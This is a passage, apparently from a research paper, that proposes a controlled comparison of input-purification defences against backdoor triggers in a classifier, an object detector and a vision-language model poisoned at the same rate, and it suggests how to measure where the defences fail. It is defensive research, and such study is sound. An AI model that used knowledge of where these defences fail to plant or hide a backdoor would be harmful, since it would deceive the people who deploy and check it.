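A more informative comparison would use the same purifiers, with settings fixed in advance, on a classifier, a detector and a vision-language model poisoned with the same trigger at the same rate. For the detector, mAP on purified clean images should be measured separately for small and large objects. For the vision-language model, the test should include questions about small details such as printed text, and BDMAE's label-based score should be adapted to check whether the answer changes. If the pixel defences still failed only on the vision-language model, the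 argument for defences that act on attention would be much stronger.
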